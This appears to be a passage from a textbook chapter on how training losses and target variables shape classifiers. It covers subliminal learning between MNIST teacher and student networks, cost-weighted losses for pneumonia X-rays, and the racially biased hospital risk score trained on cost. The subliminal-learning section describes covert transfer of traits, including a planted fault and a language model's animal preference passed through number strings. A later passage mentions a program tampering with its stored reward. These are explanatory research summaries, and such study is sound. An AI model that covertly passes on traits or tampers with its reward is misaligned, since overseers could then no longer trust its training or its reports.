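In all these cases, the loss compared the network's answers with labels for the images. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a network learned to classify digits from a loss that used neither digits nor labels. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated the experiment with 100 seeds.

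They start with a network that has thirteen outputs, ten for the digits and three extra ones that stand for nothing, and make two copies with the same random weights. One copy, the teacher, learns to classify MNIST digits in the usual way. Its loss uses only the ten digit outputs. The other copy, the student, receives 60,000 images of random noise, and its training adjusts the weights so that its three extra outputs match the teacher's on the same noise. In the version by Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, the student's loss for a noise image is

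$$\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{3} q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

where $q_k$ are the teacher's three extra outputs, turned into probabilities with a softmax, and $p_k$ are the student's. If the teacher's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the student's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is 0.03. It is zero when they match.

During training, the student never receives an image of a digit, a label or any of the teacher's ten digit outputs. When Kitkana and Arora tested the student on the MNIST test set, its digit outputs were right 55 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 26 to 76 per cent depending on the seed. Chauhan and Shah got 54 per cent in their main experiment, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the original result as over 50 per cent. The student can therefore read digits to some extent, though not accurately enough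 for commercial use.

Training changes the teacher's three extra outputs even though its loss does not include them. Chauhan and Shah confirm that these outputs' own weights stay at their starting values, but the outputs also depend on the same hidden layers as the digit outputs. As those layers change to suit the digits, the extra outputs change too, even on noise. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher, and adjusting its hidden layers in a similar way brings its extra outputs closer to the teacher's. Its digit outputs, whose own weights are still random, then use hidden layers that resemble those of a network trained to read digits.

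In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this account on a network with one hidden layer by changing one condition at a time.

| Student | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training at all | 8.4% |
| Same start, with training limited to the hidden layer | 73.1% |
| Same start, with training limited to the extra outputs' own weights | 8.4% |

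The shared start and the changes in the hidden layer are both essential. The student learned less of the teacher's ability when Li and colleagues had it match the teacher's extra outputs on MNIST images instead of noise. They suggest that noise tests a network in more directions at once, while images of digits resemble one another in many respects.

### Why matching the teacher lowers the digit loss

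Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the student's first step. As Chauhan and Shah state it, if the teacher and the student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's in expectation, whatever the inputs are.

A simplified version needs only a few lines. It follows the derivation by Li and colleagues and uses squared error for the student. Let both networks start at the weights $W_0$, and let the teacher take one small step to lower its digit loss $L$:

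$$\Delta_T = -\varepsilon\,\nabla L(W_0)$$

Let $J$ contain the slopes of the extra outputs with respect to every weight, for one noise image. The teacher's extra outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. The student takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, which changes its weights by

$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

To see what this does to the digit loss, multiply the change in each weight by the slope of the digit loss for that weight, and add up the results:

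$$\nabla L(W_0)\cdot\Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \le 0$$

The right-hand side is minus a square, so it can't be positive. A small step that brings the student's extra outputs closer to the teacher's on noise therefore lowers the digit loss too, unless the teacher's step left those outputs unchanged.

For example, suppose there are two weights and one extra output, and the teacher's step, with $\varepsilon = 1$, changes the weights by 3 and 1 in some small unit. The extra output rises with the first weight and falls equally fast with the second, so it rises by $3 - 1 = 2$. With $\eta = 0.5$, the student's weights change by 1 and $-1$. The change in the first weight lowers the digit loss by 3, and the change in the second, which is in the wrong direction, raises it by 1, so the digit loss falls by 2 overall.

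If the student and teacher start from different random weights, the gap between their outputs comes mostly from that difference. Closing the gap moves the student's weights in directions that have no particular connection with digits, and the formula no longer contains a square.

The argument is exact only for very small steps near the shared start, and real training goes further. Chauhan and Shah measured how much further it could go by training teachers with different step sizes. With a step size of 0.001, the teacher reached 96.2 per cent accuracy and its student 49.9. With 0.01, the teacher still reached 94.8 per cent, but the student fell to 10.4, no better than guessing. The second teacher's extra outputs carried almost as much information about the digits as those of a teacher trained with small steps, but its weights had moved too far from the start for the student to use that information.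 Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, similarly found that the student improves as the teacher's weights move away from the start and gets worse when they move too far.

Zhang and Chen also tried a more realistic setup, since few networks in use have spare outputs to copy. Their teacher classified both digits and pictures of clothes, and they trained it to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from a version without the fault and matched only the teacher's digit outputs, on ordinary MNIST images. In a small fully connected network, the student made the trouser-sandal error about 41 per cent as often as its teacher, though this varied considerably between runs. In convolutional networks, the family that includes LeNet-5, almost none of the fault transferred to the student.

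The need for a shared start may also be less strict in other settings. Cloud and colleagues are better known for finding the same effect in language models, where a teacher that prefers owls can pass the preference on through strings of numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested such transfers between many pairs of models and counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97 per cent of students met this test, and the median gain in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19 per cent met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The effect was much weaker without a shared start, but 19 per cent is too many for chance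 to explain. In Li and colleagues' tests of the digit experiment, students with different starts remained at chance level.

### Two students with the same loss

The theorem covers only the first step, but the student in the MNIST experiment takes about 300 steps. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured throughout training whether the direction that improves the match on noise also lowers the digit loss. It did on 78 per cent of steps, but the two directions were barely aligned, with an average of 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

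To test whether such a slight tendency could explain the result, they trained another set of students without it. Whenever a training step would have lowered the digit loss, they subtracted the part that would have done so. These students classified 10 per cent of the test digits correctly, the same as guessing. Yet these students learned to match the teacher's extra outputs as well as the other students had, and the two groups' training loss curves look identical.

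Those loss curves alone do not show which students can read digits. Both groups were trained on the same targets and reached about the same loss, but one classifies more than half of the test digits correctly and the other can only guess. Digits do not appear in the loss formula, and they affected the students only through the teacher's labelled images and the random weights from which both networks began.

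## Detecting pneumonia: whether the costs of errors belong in the loss

The digit reader's error rate counts every mistake equally, and the bank's rule for rejecting cheques assigned the same penalty to every misread amount. Other classifiers make mistakes that differ greatly in seriousness. In 2015 Google's photo service labelled pictures of Black people as "gorillas". An ordinary error count treats that as one wrong label, no worse than mistaking a spaniel for a terrier. Google responded by blocking the label, and Wired reported in 2018 that the block was still in place. The block limited the labels the service could give, regardless of what its network had learned. Russell (2022) makes the general point in *If We Succeed* that the measure of an AI system's success is what happens in the world when people use it, not how accurate its predictions are.

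When a program checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, a false alarm is an inconvenience, but a missed case can be fatal. Suppose doctors judge a miss to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers can build that weight into the loss function, so that it shapes the training, or they can train the network as if all errors were equal and apply the weight afterwards, in the decision rule. In theory, the two methods lead to the same decisions. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the second method usually worked better, even when both were scored with the weighted loss.

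### Two routes to a threshold of 1 per cent

Let $q$ be the probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia, and let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss 99. If the program answers "no pneumonia", the expected cost is $99q$. If it answers "pneumonia", the expected cost is $1-q$. It should therefore raise the alarm when

$$99q > 1 - q, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q > \frac{1}{100}$$

Training the network with ordinary cross-entropy is simpler. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, so the ideal output is $q$ itself, and the program flags every X-ray with an output above 1 per cent.

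The other route multiplies the loss on every pneumonia image by a weight $w$, here 99. For an X-ray with probability $q$ and an output of $p$, the expected loss becomes

$$-wq\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the slope to zero, as for the ambiguous 4 earlier, gives the ideal output

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

| True probability of pneumonia | Ideal output with a weight of 99 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
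| 0.1% | 9% | No alarm |
| 1% | 50% | Tie |
| 5% | 84% | Alarm |
| 50% | 99% | Alarm |
| 90% | 99.9% | Alarm |

The weighted output is above 50 per cent exactly when the true probability is above 1 per cent. A program that gives the more probable answer according to its weighted output therefore flags the same X-rays as one that applies the 1 per cent rule to true probabilities.

The weighted output is no longer the probability of pneumonia, though. A doctor who reads "84 per cent" on the screen and takes it at face value will badly overrate a risk of 5 per cent. Autor and colleagues give a formula for undoing the weights, which in this case is

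$$q = \frac{p/99}{p/99 + 1 - p}$$

and turns the 84 back into 5.

A weight for each class also describes costs crudely, because it depends only on what the image really shows. Extra weight on pictures of people would have penalised Google's network as much for mistaking a person for a statue as for the error that caused the offence. To penalise those errors differently, developers need a cost for every pair of true class and answer. The decision rule then calculates the expected cost of each possible answer and picks the answer with the lowest. If the offensive label has a cost of 1,000 when the picture shows a person, and giving no label always has a cost of 1, the program should use that label only when the probability of a person is below one in a thousand.

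Developers can put such a table into the loss as well. Autor and colleagues work with utilities, which are higher for better outcomes, and define

$$\ell_u(p, y) = -\sum_{k} u(k, y)\,\log p_k$$

where $u(k, y)$ is the value of answering $k$ when the truth is $y$. They prove that the ideal output for each answer is then its expected utility divided by the total for all the answers. The decision rule only has to pick the highest output. The formula with $w$ is the special case in which a right answer about pneumonia is worth $w$, a right answer about anything else is worth 1, and wrong answers are worth nothing.

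### X-rays, cats and maple trees

Many developers assume that a network trained on people's actual costs will serve those people better, because the costs can then influence what it learns. Autor and colleagues call this the aligned learning premise and tested it on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

The X-rays came from a public collection of 112,120 images with computer-generated labels for up to fourteen diseases. The researchers kept the 91,324 images that had a single label, including "no finding", and used 70 per cent of them for training and 20 per cent for testing. They started from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. For CIFAR, they used a transformer, a newer type of network, which had also been trained on photographs.

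In all but one of the experiments, one class counted 99 times as much as any other. For the photographs, they gave this weight to the hardest class, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100, because the network was already nearly perfect on the rest. They trained every network five times with the weighted loss and five times without weights, then converted the outputs of the unweighted networks with the formula for $p$, extended to many classes. To keep the comparison fair, they scaled the weights so that a network that output only the frequency of each class would have the same loss with or without weights.

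With many classes, the threshold for reporting pneumonia is no longer exactly 1 per cent. The system multiplies each probability by its class's weight and chooses the class with the largest result. If an X-ray has a 60 per cent probability of "no finding", 39.3 per cent of infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) and 0.7 per cent of pneumonia, and only pneumonia has a weight of 99 while the others have a weight of 1, the answer is pneumonia, because 99 times 0.7 is 69.3, which is more than 60.

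Autor and colleagues want a loss function to have two properties. Internal alignment concerns the training objective and means that training on the loss produces the network that does best on that same loss. External alignment concerns an evaluation measure that stands for what people want, and means that the network, combined with a decision rule, gives people the highest expected utility. They measured internal alignment by the weighted loss on test images (lower is better) and external alignment by the average utility of the answers (higher is better). The table gives the averages over five runs.

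| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, later adjustment | Utility, weighted training | Utility, later adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
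| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Later adjustment had the lower average loss in every row. For pneumonia the average was 7 per cent lower, and the worst of the five adjusted networks (0.755) had a lower loss than the best of the five weighted ones (0.796). If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance once in 252 tries. Every adjusted network also had a lower loss than every weighted one for all the other classes except infiltration, where the average was only 1.4 per cent lower and the two sets of runs overlapped.

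The evidence on utility is much weaker. Utility rose by nearly 6 per cent for pneumonia, but for cardiomegaly and infiltration it did not change to three decimal places. For cats, the loss fell by 27 per cent, the largest drop in the table, but the gain in utility was equivalent to recognising only about one more cat in a thousand. Better probabilities improve decisions only when they move an image across the threshold, and the network already classified nearly all the cats correctly.

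Developers still have to take the costs of errors into account. When the researchers used the unweighted networks for pneumonia without adjusting their outputs, the results were clearly worse on both measures than those of weighted training. A program that reports pneumonia only when it is the most probable answer will miss many patients whose risk is well above 1 per cent.

### Why weights might make a network learn less

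Autor and colleagues explain the result by treating the loss function as an incentive scheme, an idea from economics. The loss rewards the network for giving the best output given what it has learned, and also for learning more. They argue that weighting the loss by the costs of errors gets the first reward right but can weaken the second.

In the table of ideal outputs, a weighted network that can tell a 5 per cent risk from a 50 per cent risk should output 84 for the first and 99 for the second. These outputs are so close that the distinction hardly affects the loss. Without weights, the ideal outputs are 5 and 50, so the distinction affects the loss a lot.

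To estimate the size of the effect, suppose a set of X-rays consists of two equal groups that the network cannot yet tell apart, so it gives every X-ray the output that suits the average risk. We can then calculate how much the average loss falls once the network learns to separate the groups. For a fair comparison, the two weights add up to 2 in both kinds of training. They are 1 and 1 in ordinary training, and 1.98 and 0.02 in weighted training.

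| Risks in the two groups | Fall in the ordinary loss | Fall in the weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 50% | 0.142 | 0.013 |
| 0.1% and 2% | 0.0053 | 0.0060 |

For the first pair, weighting removes more than 90% of the reward. Autor and colleagues point out that multiplying both weights by ten would not restore it, because developers would have to shrink the training steps to match.

For the second pair, however, the weighted loss rewards the distinction slightly more than the ordinary loss does. The hospital needs this distinction because the two risks lie on either side of the 1 per cent threshold, whereas patients with risks of 5 and 50 per cent both get an alarm. One could therefore argue that the weights direct the training to the distinctions that matter, and that the network loses nothing of value by neglecting the others.

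The experiments count against that defence. The networks trained without weights did better on the weighted loss, even though that loss gives little credit for separating a 5 per cent risk from a 50 per cent risk. They must have learned something that the weighted loss does reward and that the networks trained with weights missed. Perhaps the signs that separate 5 from 50 per cent, such as a faint shadow in one lung, also help with the harder cases near the threshold. Training that strongly rewards the easy distinction would then also teach the network part of the hard one. The theory in the paper does not settle whether this guess is right, because it describes what the loss rewards at each level of knowledge but not the path that gradient descent takes.

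The result is odd because weighted training could have produced the adjusted network itself. The softmax at the end of these networks exponentiates the scores, so multiplying the probability of pneumonia by 99 and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 has the same effect as adding the logarithm of 99, about 4.6, to the pneumonia score. This changes one constant in the last layer and leaves the network's design the same. Training that always found the best available network would therefore have matched or beaten the adjusted network on the weighted loss, at least with unlimited data. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, call the belief that an algorithm learns optimally to minimise its training loss a "folk theory" that rests on a shaky foundation.

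Limited data is another possible explanation, unrelated to incentives. Pneumonia makes up about 0.3 per cent of the training images, or roughly 200 X-rays. If each counts 99 times, the average loss depends heavily on the quirks of those 200. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, the weighted average over some 64,000 X-rays is about as noisy as an unweighted average over 3,500. Weighted training may therefore fit chance features of a small sample. The study gives losses only for test images, so they can't show whether the weighted networks failed to fit the training images or fitted them and then did badly on new ones. For infiltration, the most common of the four diseases, the same formula gives about 7,900. That would be consistent with the small gain for infiltration, but four diseases are too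 few to establish a pattern.

Autor and colleagues consider a version of this explanation. Statisticians have long known that when all observations are equally noisy, an unweighted estimate is more precise than a weighted one. Autor and colleagues argue that if this were the reason, unweighted networks should also score better without the later adjustment, and they don't. The argument is not conclusive. Without the adjustment, an unweighted network's target is 5 per cent where the target under the weighted loss is 84, so it would score badly however precise it was. The two networks have the same target only after the adjustment, and then the unweighted one does score better, as the statistical explanation predicts.

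Weights also have a limited effect in a very flexible network. If the network can memorise its training images, it can bring the loss on each one close to zero, and multiplying that loss by 99 or any other fixed weight leaves it close to zero. Weighted and unweighted training therefore have the same minimum, and the weights affect only the route towards it and where the developers stop. In the pneumonia experiment, the lowest test losses all came within the first ten of forty passes through the training images.

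### How far the result reaches

Autor and colleagues published the study as a working paper, without peer review. Its practical claim rests on two kinds of task, and every comparison used a ratio of 99 to 1, except for one experiment in which the weights depended on how common each class was. A hospital with a ratio of 5 to 1 could see a much smaller difference, because the weighted outputs for risks of 5 and 50 per cent would still be far apart, at about 21 and 83 per cent.

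The X-ray task was also simpler than diagnosis in a hospital, because the researchers kept only images with one label and dropped more than 20,000 X-rays that showed several diseases. The test set probably contained only 50 or 60 cases of pneumonia, so a few of them could noticeably change the utility, and the researchers mention this dependence on single images. Repeating the training five times shows how much the results vary with the random choices in training, but not how much they would vary with other patients. Wrong labels are also a concern, because in weighted training one healthy patient mislabelled as a pneumonia case counts as much as 99 correctly labelled healthy ones.

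For each network, the researchers reported the best result on the test images at any point in training, which overstates how well both methods perform. This cannot explain the gap in the pneumonia loss, because later adjustment was ahead after every pass and in every run. A more serious concern is that both methods used the same standard settings, including the initial size of the training steps, and weighted training might have done better with steps chosen to suit it.

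In earlier work with only two classes, pneumonia or not, three of the same researchers found a smaller difference in the same direction. It was statistically significant but too small to matter much economically. They infer that the harm grows with the complexity of the task. That is possible, but the problem is usually described with two classes, as it is at the start of this section, and in that case the choice of method may make little practical difference. This agrees with Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who worked on unequal error costs, who suspected in 2001 that putting costs into training would change performance little compared with putting them into the decision. Autor and colleagues believe they are the first to show that putting costs into training can do harm.

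They also concede that weighted training might be the better choice where the early part of learning is very easy. For probabilities near the extremes, the weighted loss rewards further learning more than the ordinary loss does, as the pair of 0.1 and 2 per cent illustrates. The study contains no case where weighted training was better for this reason. It did worst relative to ordinary training on CIFAR-10, which looks like a candidate because the network recognised nearly all the cats.

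### Costs, rarity and a change of hospital

Developers also use weights for a reason unrelated to the cost of errors. They often weight a rare class by the inverse of its frequency so that the network does not neglect it. If 0.3 per cent of the images show pneumonia, each of these counts about 332 times as much as an image without it. A weight has the same effect whatever the reason for it, so the program will raise the alarm when the risk of pneumonia reaches 0.3 per cent, as if doctors had judged a miss to be 332 times as bad as a false alarm. When Autor and colleagues weighted all the X-ray classes in this way, later adjustment again did better than weighting, with a loss of 0.696 against 0.723 and a utility of 0.130 against 0.125.

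Leaving the weights out of training keeps the two matters separate, so a change in costs requires no retraining, as with the bank's threshold for rejecting cheques. If the doctors decide that a miss is only 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold rises from 1 to 2 per cent. The owner of a weighted network could also avoid retraining by first correcting its outputs for the old weights, but that would not recover anything the network had failed to learn because of them.

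A change of patients calls for a different correction. Suppose the program moves from a hospital where 0.3 per cent of X-rays show pneumonia to an emergency department where 3 per cent do. If pneumonia looks the same in both places, the developers can multiply each class's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. An X-ray with a 0.5 per cent risk of pneumonia at the hospital would have a 4.9 per cent risk in the emergency department. The costs of errors haven't changed, so the alarm threshold stays at 1 per cent, and this X-ray now triggers an alarm.

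## A hospital risk score trained on cost and used to judge need

The labels on the chest X-rays were sometimes wrong, but they were meant to record what the doctors wanted to know. Developers often have no such label, so they train a system on a target variable that stands in for what its users care about. For example, American hospitals used a risk score to find the patients who most needed extra care, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

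The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals must choose whom to enrol. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used score, with unusual access to its inputs, outputs and training target. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum developed the score.

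### The same score for sicker patients

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict their total medical spending in the following year. The inputs did not include race. For the care programme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

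To measure illness separately from spending, the researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8. This count includes only diagnosed conditions and may miss illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients.

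The score looked fair when measured against cost, its training target. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 and $4,995.

Both results can hold because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. At the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, and the gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients, but their data do not separate these causes.

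Suppose, for example, that a year of care costs $2,000 per condition for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A predicted cost of $8,000 then means four conditions for a white patient and five for a Black patient. The prediction is exactly right for both. If $C$ is next year's cost, $H$ the number of conditions and $R$ the score, the study found

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx \mathbb{E}[C \mid R, \text{white}] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

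Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent this, because last year's bills were among the inputs and already reflected the lower spending.

### Why better training would not have helped

A careful reader could find the mislabelled digits in MNIST, but here every label could be correct, since the bills really were that size. A program that predicted each bill to the dollar would still give the same score to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five if their bills were equal. Its training loss would be zero, so gradient descent would not correct this.

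Fitting the cost model more closely to the hospital might have made matters worse. The commercial developer had trained its score on a national sample. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own cost predictor on this hospital's patients, 14.1 per cent of the people in its top 3 per cent were Black, compared with 17.7 per cent for the commercial score.

More patients would not have solved the problem either. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difficulty with a simple model of measuring someone's height:

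$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

Here $h$ is the true height, $\hat{h}_n$ the $n$-th measurement and $\epsilon_n$ its error. With a ruler, the errors are usually small and random, so they cancel out when you average many measurements. On dating websites, men overstate their height by more than women do, and averaging a million profiles doesn't remove that difference. Spending has this kind of systematic error as a measure of need.

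Extra inputs can even do harm. Travel time to the nearest clinic might improve a forecast of spending, since people who live far away go less often, but it would lower the scores of distant patients who are just as ill. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses the choice of inputs for this same hospital problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* mentions a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These identify people who use a lot of health care and are not relevant to stroke.

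Weighting misses more heavily than false alarms, as in the pneumonia experiments, wouldn't help either. With cost as the label, a "miss" is an expensive patient whom the program ranked too low, so giving a low rank to a very ill but cheap patient doesn't count as one. The usual test on held-out patients wouldn't reveal these errors either. Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that nobody can tell when a model is making mistakes if the training and test data are mislabelled in the same way. The wider industry had this problem too. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used scores of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

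### Three targets and three lists of patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three programs on the same patients, changing only the target variable. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each program ranked highest among those held out of training.

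| Target in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | **16.5%** | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | **21.5%** | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | **14.8%** | 26.7% |

Each of the three predictors was the best at finding what its developers had trained it to find. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the three as notably similar in performance, and the health predictor almost matched the cost predictor on avoidable costs. But the health predictor's list covered 41 per cent more of the chronic illness than the cost predictor's list, and its share of Black patients was nearly twice as high.

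The study's most quoted figure is larger. If Black and white patients with the same score were equally healthy, the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This number comes from a simulation, not a retrained program. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the two at the margin were equally ill. The swaps used the patients' actual conditions, which no program could know in advance, and never moved sick white patients up from below the cut-off. The 46.5 per cent therefore shows the size of the gap, but the 26.7 per cent is a better guide to what a hospital would get by changing the target.

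Doctors made the final decision on enrolment, but they corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the care programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference is well within what chance could produce. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 per cent.

The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, without changing the inputs or the training process. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The new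 target was still experimental at the time of publication, but they hoped to build it into a later version of the product.

### How a purpose becomes a column in a database

Hospitals wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Benefit is hard to predict because it is the difference between a patient's health with the programme and without it, and nobody observes both. Hospitals therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. This is plausible, but some very ill patients may be past the point where extra appointments can help. Need isn't recorded anywhere either, so developers replaced it with cost, which insurers record for every patient.

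Jacobs and Wallach call a quantity such as need a construct, something people can't observe directly and must infer from things they can. They argue that computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its stand-in as the same thing, and they propose checks from the social sciences. One is to compare the stand-in with related facts that weren't used to build it. Comparing the scores with blood tests is a check of this kind, and a developer with access to the records could have done it before selling the score.

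Passi and Barocas describe how such a substitution happened at one company. One of them spent six months with a corporate data science team whose client sold car dealers the details of people looking for loans. The client wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. After much discussion, the team defined a good lead as one that a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team tried to predict whether a person's credit score was above 500 instead. Even that failed, because many of the recorded scores were ranges such as 476 to 525, which include values on both sides of 500. The best models did only slightly better than a coin flip in that range, and the company halted the project.

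The substitutions would have changed who got a loan. A program trained on dealers' past decisions could have sent someone with a score of 480 to a dealer who accepts such customers, whereas the cut-off at 500 would have excluded that person at every dealer. But the program would also have copied any prejudice in those decisions. Passi and Barocas report that the team never explicitly debated these consequences and chose on the basis of data, cost and business needs.

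More recent interviews suggest that this is normal. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, asked fifteen data scientists in health care and education how they choose target variables. They mostly started from the data they already had and tried one target after another, whereas most textbooks advise defining the concept first and then collecting data that measure it. They wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, predictable, portable and affordable. Total cost meets most of these criteria very well, which may explain its popularity. Their methods included swapping one target for another and combining several into one, as the manufacturer did with its new index. Fifteen interviews can't show how common each habit is, but they do suggest that the available data will often influence the choice more than advice to "choose a valid target".

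Cost is also sometimes the right target. An insurer setting next year's budget wants to know next year's bills, and the score predicted these about equally well for both groups. Raising the predictions for Black patients to reflect their illnesses would make the budget less accurate. The finance department can therefore be right to use the same weights, trained with the same loss, that are wrong for the nurses who run the care programme.

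The manufacturer also argued that care programmes exist partly to save money, and that the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Obermeyer and colleagues call this argument reasonable, but the evidence is that these programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent emergencies, and increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about savings would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs.

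### Checking the target

Researchers now use the case to test auditing methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares the same three targets using a tool that needs little data, and reports that 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available, were enough to identify the least biased one. A hospital could run such a comparison before training the full system, if someone has thought of the alternative targets and recorded them.

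Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, looked for errors that cancel out in an average. They used an artificial data set that the 2019 researchers had published in place of the confidential records, and converted the cost score into a prediction of chronic illness. They sorted patients into groups whose records pointed to similar levels of illness, and computed the average error in each. They detected no average error across all patients, but the score predicted too little illness for the sickest third and too much for the rest. If the prediction were 0.6 conditions too low for a third of patients and 0.3 too high for the rest, for instance, the average error would be zero.

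The pockets also separate two explanations for a racial gap. Black patients were over-represented in the sickest third, where the score was too low for both Black and white patients. A gap between the two groups remained within that third, so correcting the score for very ill patients in general would remove only part of the difference. The audit needs a record of illness to compare with the score, and Modenesi and colleagues note that an audit against costs alone could not have found the problem.

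A digit label is closer to a measurement of height than to a measurement of need, because it nearly always names the digit the bank wants and anyone can check it against the image. To create a similar problem, the developers would have to train the cheque reader on the amounts the bank had paid out in the past and give it the branch as an input. If the clerks at one branch had habitually underpaid, the program would learn to underpay there too, and a test against past payments would count those answers as correct.

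## Whether a trained digit classifier has a goal of its own

A cheque reader trained on one branch's past underpayments would keep underpaying customers, but few people would say it wanted to cheat them. People are less careful about saying that a network "is trying to minimise its loss", which sounds like a plain description of training. In 2022 two AI alignment researchers, Ramana Kumar and Alex Turner, argued online about the closely related question of whether a loss function can capture what its designers want, using a digit classifier as one of their examples.

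### Can a loss capture what someone wants?

Turner had asked for a concrete case, and Kumar began with noughts and crosses. If you want a program that wins, a reward (a loss with the sign reversed) of +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat seems to capture that goal. Turner accepted this for the abstract game but not for a game played on a real computer. By one common definition, a reward matches a goal only if every program that earns the most reward does what the designers want. A program that tampered with the stored reward would also earn the most, so the reward does not meet this definition, though this causes no trouble for anyone who trains such programs.

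Kumar then considered a function that gives the right answer for every possible greyscale image 96 pixels wide and 96 high, with 256 shades for each pixel. The answer is 0 to 9 for a clear digit and X for anything ambiguous or not a digit. Kumar claimed that this function captures what he wants from a digit classifier, at least for some uses, such as reading characters through a camera of that resolution. He did not know how to write the function down, but developers can collect images whose labels agree with it and compute a loss from them. He thought that this loss also captures what he wants, though imperfectly, because training may not reach the lowest loss and the network may misclassify new images.

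The function describes the task, which is one of the five senses of "objective". It also gives an answer for letters and blanks, which a list of ten digits does not. Somebody still has to decide how unclear a 4 must be before the answer becomes X, and for a bank that depends on how much its clerks cost.

The inheritance is thinner than it sounds. The number of possible images is

$$256^{96 \times 96} = 256^{9216} \approx 10^{22194}$$

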